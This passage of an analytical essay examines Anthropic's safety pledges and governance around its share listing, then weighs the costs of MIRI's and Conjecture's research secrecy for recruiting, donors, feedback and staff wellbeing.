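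Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement point by point. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to show it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. This was a pledge to pause if safety required it, much like the one Anthropic had removed from its written policy in February.

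By then, many of the company's former allies no longer accepted such assurances. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. These critics don't necessarily represent the field, and hundreds of safety-minded people still worked at the company. But Anthropic had hired many of its first employees from the safety community, so losing that community's trust was a serious setback.

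### Why the promises were hard to keep

Whether a release breaks the promise Moskovitz remembered depends on what "meaningfully" means. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record on Epoch's index by 5 points. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the release equaled about four months of the usual progress. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is meaningful. If two companies took turns beating each other by 5 points, each could call its own step small, but after six releases the frontier would have moved as far as it would in more than two years at the usual rate.

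A company that promises to stay just behind the frontier also has to keep improving its models as other companies advance. Anthropic wanted models close enough to the frontier for its research to be relevant, so it had to improve them about as fast as its rivals improved theirs. A company in that position contributes to the race even if it never leads. It also can't see its competitors' unreleased models, so it has to guess whether a launch will put it ahead and could break its promise by mistake.

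Commercial pressure on Anthropic grew as the company did. Its 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR, and each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. A delay that lowers the share price would now cost the people deciding on it a lot of money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, can appoint four of the seven directors. But the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to override the trust in a dispute about safety.

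Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Its decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is a good example. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always.

Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce its early promises. The understanding about launches was private, so critics had to argue about who remembered it correctly. The Responsible Scaling Policy was public, but Anthropic could rewrite it. In 2023 the company said it planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. In September 2026 it went further and committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have access similar to an employee's and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. By November it had started working with some.

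On November 30, Anthropic promised that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Evaluators can check a promise this specific much more easily than a vague one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

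These restraints on training and internal use, which Anthropic's earlier statements had left almost untouched, are real but small. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He imagines Anthropic building six more generations of Claude once AI is improving itself. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because staff could continue the research with older models. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the wait to cost the company much.

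The 14-day promise applies only to models that advance the frontier, which implies that Anthropic expects to keep advancing it. An evaluator could check the dates but would still need to know whether "the frontier" includes rivals' unreleased models and decide which research is "aimed at" capabilities. A new model could spend its first two weeks on alignment research and still produce methods or tools that make the next model more capable.

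## What secrecy has cost in collaboration and credibility

When MIRI made its research private by default in 2018, it predicted five costs:

- It would have more trouble attracting and evaluating new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would get less help from its insights.
- It would get fewer ideas and less feedback from outsiders.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support.
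- Keeping secrets would have social costs and create extra work.

Nate Soares promised to work hard to offset the difficulty secrecy would cause MIRI in recruiting researchers, and he wasn't very worried that MIRI would do less to help researchers elsewhere. He expected MIRI to feel more or less the full effect of three other problems: less outside feedback, more trouble raising money, and the burden of keeping secrets. He was probably right about the feedback and the burden of secrecy, which former staff have described in detail. He seems to have been too pessimistic about money, at least at first.

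### Recruiting people who can't see the work

MIRI kept growing for more than a year after it adopted the policy. It found some of its staff through four-day workshops on AI risk, run with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. One programmer from France did a paid two-day project for MIRI and then attended a workshop in California, but MIRI turned him down afterward. The recruiter had guessed that he knew too little about AI safety, but thought he was talented enough to be worth the risk.

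Getting to know candidates this way costs more than letting them read published papers and decide whether to apply. But the workshops also prepared people for jobs at other organizations, so it is unclear how much of the expense was due to secrecy. Some of MIRI's hiring problems had other causes. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* describes applying in February 2020 for a software engineering job. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented it from hiring, but never did.

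*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) provides better evidence of a cost to recruitment. In it, two LessWrong users interview Kwa about his work on a small MIRI team from September 2022 to September 2023. Soares mentored the team but withheld most of his detailed ideas about AI because he thought they were too close to capabilities insights. Kwa advised anyone joining a similar project to start with a better understanding of Soares's worldview than he'd had. Candidates will struggle to get that understanding if even team members don't hear most of Soares's detailed ideas.

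### What donors could judge

An independent reviewer compared AI safety organizations for donors every year, mainly by reading what each had published and weighing it against the organization's budget. A month after MIRI announced its policy, the reviewer wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions, and found this "very awkward to deal with".

The reviewer thought that refusing to fund secret work would give researchers a financial reason to publish dangerous results. The reviewer also saw a problem with funding anyone who says that their work is important and must stay secret, because donors couldn't tell a brilliant team from one that has produced nothing, enjoys feeling important or is hiding something bad.

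The reviewer considered three ways out:

- Donors could rely on researchers whose moral principles they understood and trusted completely. The reviewer didn't think that MIRI met this standard, or that many other organizations did.
- Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it. The reviewer joked that if MIRI was already doing this, it was keeping the arrangement secret too, which was perhaps reassuring.
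- Donors could hope that employees would expose any wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas.

The second option is the most promising, because it gives small donors some evidence without publishing anything. It works only if the large donors understand the research and are independent enough to admit that they made a bad grant.

A comparison based on published work was bound to make MIRI look expensive. The 2019 review discussed six works led by researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and two led by MIRI researchers. The center spent $2 million that year and MIRI spent $6 million, which comes to about $330,000 per work for the center and $3 million for MIRI. The comparison is crude, since one good paper can be worth more than ten others, and it gives no credit for MIRI's private research. But donors who couldn't see that research had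 little other evidence to judge by.

The reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's 2019 admission of slow progress, arguing that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic or salesy an organization is. That seems too dismissive, since the admission could have cost MIRI donations. The reviewer also worried that talented people sometimes spend years on pointless work in isolation. That worry looks more justified in hindsight, since MIRI's main private program largely failed.

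Even so, MIRI kept raising money. Its spending rose from $3.75 million in 2018 to $6 million in 2019, and it planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020. Its reserves grew from roughly $7 million to about $9.35 million, including pledges. Secrecy may still have put off some donors, and nobody knows how much an open MIRI would have raised. MIRI had a reputation from many years of public work, and its past supporters included Open Philanthropy. Secrecy would probably hurt fundraising much more at a new organization that had never published anything.

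### Lost feedback and overlapping work

Kwa's team is the clearest example of secrecy cutting researchers off from useful criticism. Team members could share their own ideas at their discretion, but needed permission to share any that came from Soares. The project was meant to teach them how Soares thought, so they could hardly separate his ideas from their own. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights had grown out of which earlier ones. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing at all.

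Late in the project, the team talked to an outside safety researcher, who pointed out serious problems with their work. The main one was that their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect many easy discoveries. Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard these criticisms earlier.

Kwa had also hoped that Soares understood ways for AI to go wrong that everyone else was neglecting, but the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, was already thinking about them. This is the nearest thing to a documented case of duplicated work. It is a mild one, because two groups can learn different things from the same problem and Soares later published some of his views.

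Secrecy was only one of the team's problems. Its members had little research experience, and Soares met them for about four hours a day, only one week in six. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, thought poor communication with Soares had roughly doubled the project's length. He found the security rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more on the project than at any other time in his life. But he agreed that it had failed to solve any part of alignment.

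Soares later said that the team's promises of privacy were to one of its members, Vivek Hebbar, and to Hebbar's best judgment, rather than to Soares himself. He had tried to explain this to everyone but thought he might not have succeeded. If so, the team was burdened by stricter rules than he intended.

Kwa suggested that a team like his should work in public until it gets impressive results, then go private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. He also pointed out that a team that is stuck probably has little worth hiding and would benefit a lot from advice. His suggestion is good for beginners, but it doesn't protect against an idea that looks harmless when first published, as the explanation of induction heads did.

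There is less evidence about other collaborations. An experienced programmer who had worked with MIRI for about 16 months said some of what he wanted to do didn't seem to work in private, because he needed much more outside feedback. He kept those projects public and helped with MIRI's private work where his experience was useful. No published account appears to describe a partnership that broke down because of secrecy, but people who never heard about a project wouldn't know they had missed a chance to join it.

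According to the 2019 charity review, MIRI's secrecy had probably also worsened its isolation from academic philosophy. Two academic philosophers had criticized MIRI's decision theory. The reviewer thought most of their objections missed the point, but they convinced the reviewer that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were arguing against. Secrecy can't be the main cause of this isolation, because MIRI had published its decision theory openly for years, and a leading philosophy journal had just accepted one of its papers on the subject.

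Soares had expected outsiders to lose little help because few people used MIRI's ideas. The failure of the main private program suggests he was right, though an account of why it failed might have saved somebody else from trying the same thing. The charity reviewer was more worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to talented people deciding whether to join it.

Work can also stay secret after there is no longer a reason to withhold it. The reviewer knew of a piece of work that MIRI had withheld in 2010 and, as far as the reviewer knew, had never released. The reviewer wrote that everyone might have forgotten about it.

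Organizations could limit these losses by sharing secrets with one another. *Conjecture internal infohazard policy* says that secrecy can hurt productivity. Conjecture hoped that shared rules would help, but the rules never spread widely enough to show whether they would. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* prefers a single central organization, where the best researchers would share ideas freely with colleagues but not with outsiders. It says that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this role.

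### Secrecy between colleagues

One reason may be that MIRI's staff also kept secrets from each other. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, the year before it announced its policy. She said researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might have to say so. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

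Such a rule would make collaboration harder even in a small organization. Ten projects make 45 possible pairs, and the executive would have to spot every useful overlap without much help from the researchers. The rule would also protect very little. A commenter pointed out that it concealed only who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would not nearly be enough to show anyone how to build better AI. The commenter suggested letting people say that they had a secret project without saying which one, and Conjecture's policy later allowed this.

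Soares remembered the episode differently. Some researchers wanted to do closed research, and the staff kept debating how much of each project should be private, including the names of the people on it. He recalled trying to stop them from circling these questions "like moths to a flame", and saying something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor replied that she had heard the rule announced at a meeting and had complained about it, and that MIRI might then have changed it. The accounts differ on whether there was a rule, but in both, secrecy took up a lot of the researchers' attention, which is good evidence for the overhead MIRI predicted a year later.

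Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She wrote that for more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that simple actions, such as writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, could destroy the world. She also said the episode involved psychedelic drugs.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed Taylor's explanation. He blamed the cases of psychosis she described mainly on other social groups, including one that he said encouraged drug use and paranoia about MIRI, though he acknowledged that he didn't have hard evidence for every point. Taylor rejected this in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), arguing that the main problem was having to think about terrifying possibilities while usually being unable to talk about them.

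Soares said he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt she had misconstrued some of their conversations. Someone else who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR said their own complaints were unrelated to anything Taylor described. One person's illness, with several possible causes, can't establish that secrecy makes people ill. Taylor's more modest claim, that being unable to discuss something frightening is stressful, is much easier to accept.

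Conjecture expected this kind of stress and wrote about it in its 2022 policy. Its employees were mostly young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues and spent much of that time talking about their projects. Conjecture considered providing emotional support to people on secret projects and making sure that nobody worked only on such projects. Two employees volunteered to listen to anyone who didn't want to take a problem to senior management. The company also wanted people to be able to keep a secret without losing standing among their colleagues.

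However, Conjecture didn't guarantee any of these steps, and it said in the same document that it should generally avoid employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets. That gives struggling employees a good reason to hide their difficulties. There appears to be no public record of how isolated its staff felt or whether the steps helped, so psychological harm from secrecy at Conjecture is plausible but not documented.

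Defenders of secrecy report that it can also make people feel freer, as Soares said of MIRI's closed rooms and retreats. These reports are as much evidence as Taylor's and have the same weakness, because people are judging how secrecy affected their own minds. Those who designed or chose the policy were likely to notice its benefits, and those who left unhappy its drawbacks.

The reports are also compatible. A closed group helps because its members can speak freely with each other. They lose that freedom when a rule stops them from asking about each other's work, or when a mentor can't explain his own ideas. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when a group hides its work from outsiders but shares almost everything among its members. Conjecture, however, argues for keeping secrets within small groups, because every extra person who knows a secret might leak it. A company that separates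 its projects for security therefore loses some of the benefits of free discussion.

### How beginners respond to caution

Newcomers often can't tell which ideas are dangerous, so they may treat a vague norm as stricter than anyone intended. Kwa's team may have done this with Soares's privacy agreement. The French programmer left his workshop believing there was a rule against discussing AI safety with people who hadn't asked about it. Anna Salamon, who had raised the subject, explained that she had only been describing her own habit, which was meant to give people time to absorb a frightening topic. A commenter on Kwa's account had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing" for some people, but thought that anyone who found them too burdensome could choose not to work under them.

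That choice is harder for beginners, who may not discover the costs until they have joined. They may also have few other mentors.

A member of the effective altruism movement's biosecurity community, which works to prevent catastrophic pandemics and biological attacks, made a similar complaint. Even senior people in the community, the member wrote, disagree about which information is too dangerous to share. Senior people can't easily correct a junior colleague's judgment without spreading the information further, so junior people defer to them without understanding their reasons.

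A biosecurity researcher who read a draft of this essay said that some newcomers fixate on a "gospel" of a few approved projects. The researcher was tired of people asking whether they were going to work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, when there were many other defensive measures to explore. If the same happened in AI safety, beginners would crowd into the few topics that everyone knew were safe to discuss. There is little sign of this so far, and the essay contrasted biosecurity with the "thriving" online discussion of AI alignment.

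The essay suggested a manual with clearer guidance, a closed online forum, and a hotline that newcomers could text to ask whether an idea was safe to discuss. The hotline seems especially useful for AI safety. It would be cheap to run, anxious beginners would get an answer the same day, and senior researchers would learn which norms people had misunderstood.

### Warnings that outsiders can't check

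Withholding evidence also makes it harder to persuade people that a danger is real and worth paying to prepare for. The biosecurity essay gives the example of stockpiling powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood. Buying them for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, at $500 each would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year, not including storage.

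A government would want strong reasons to spend that much, so advocates would have to explain what kind of pandemic could do irreversible damage and why ordinary protective equipment would fail against it. These are the details they are most reluctant to discuss. One of the essay writer's mentors said that this reluctance made other people suspicious and was already causing a backlash. A professor who was broadly sympathetic to the movement couldn't understand how its members expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss what it was.

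A warning can be much less persuasive when the evidence behind it is secret. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a group's warning is justified. The group would issue it 90% of the time if it was justified and 60% of the time if it wasn't, because sincere people can be wrong. Hearing the warning should raise the official's estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. Suppose an independent expert then examines the evidence, and would find it convincing 80% of the time if the warning was justified and 10% of the time if it wasn't. If the expert is convinced, the official's estimate should rise to about 92%.

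The expert can do this without publishing the evidence. So an organization can keep a dangerous secret without asking everyone to take its word for it. But it has to choose an expert whom skeptics will also trust, and they may not trust a friend of the organization.

Taylor thought MIRI had a more serious version of this problem. She wrote that it asked a lot of its employees and donors on the basis of extraordinary claims, but withheld the information they needed to judge both those claims and whether the secrecy was justified.

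Taylor's main example was a conversation with Soares. As she remembered it, he said that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, and encouraged her to work out how they fit together herself because explaining it would be dangerous. Soares recalled saying only that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights might already be in the published literature. He denied claiming to know what they were, and Taylor added his version to her account. The misunderstanding was easy to make because Soares did keep some ideas private, so a listener couldn't tell whether he was hinting at a real secret or making a general point about uncertainty.

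In the discussion of Kwa's account, a commenter sensibly argued that Soares and Yudkowsky's reputation for having dangerous insights should rest only on what others could infer from their public writing or hear from trusted people who had worked with them. Soares said he thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities if he worked on them, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them would work, since most ideas don't.

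Secrecy probably does less damage to MIRI's present campaign against superintelligence than it would to a group whose warning depended on an experiment or method it refused to describe. MIRI has set out its reasons for expecting disaster in a book that anyone can read and criticize, and the research it kept private was an attempt to find a solution.

A grantmaker who replied to the biosecurity essay pointed out that organizations in the field withhold only some information because it is dangerous. They also publish less than they could because writing takes time, they worry about public relations, and openness might upset a future donor. The grantmaker thought these obstacles were real but easier to overcome, and admitted that their own program had a long way to go. If an organization publishes everything it can safely share, outsiders can use that record to judge its claims about what it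 withholds.
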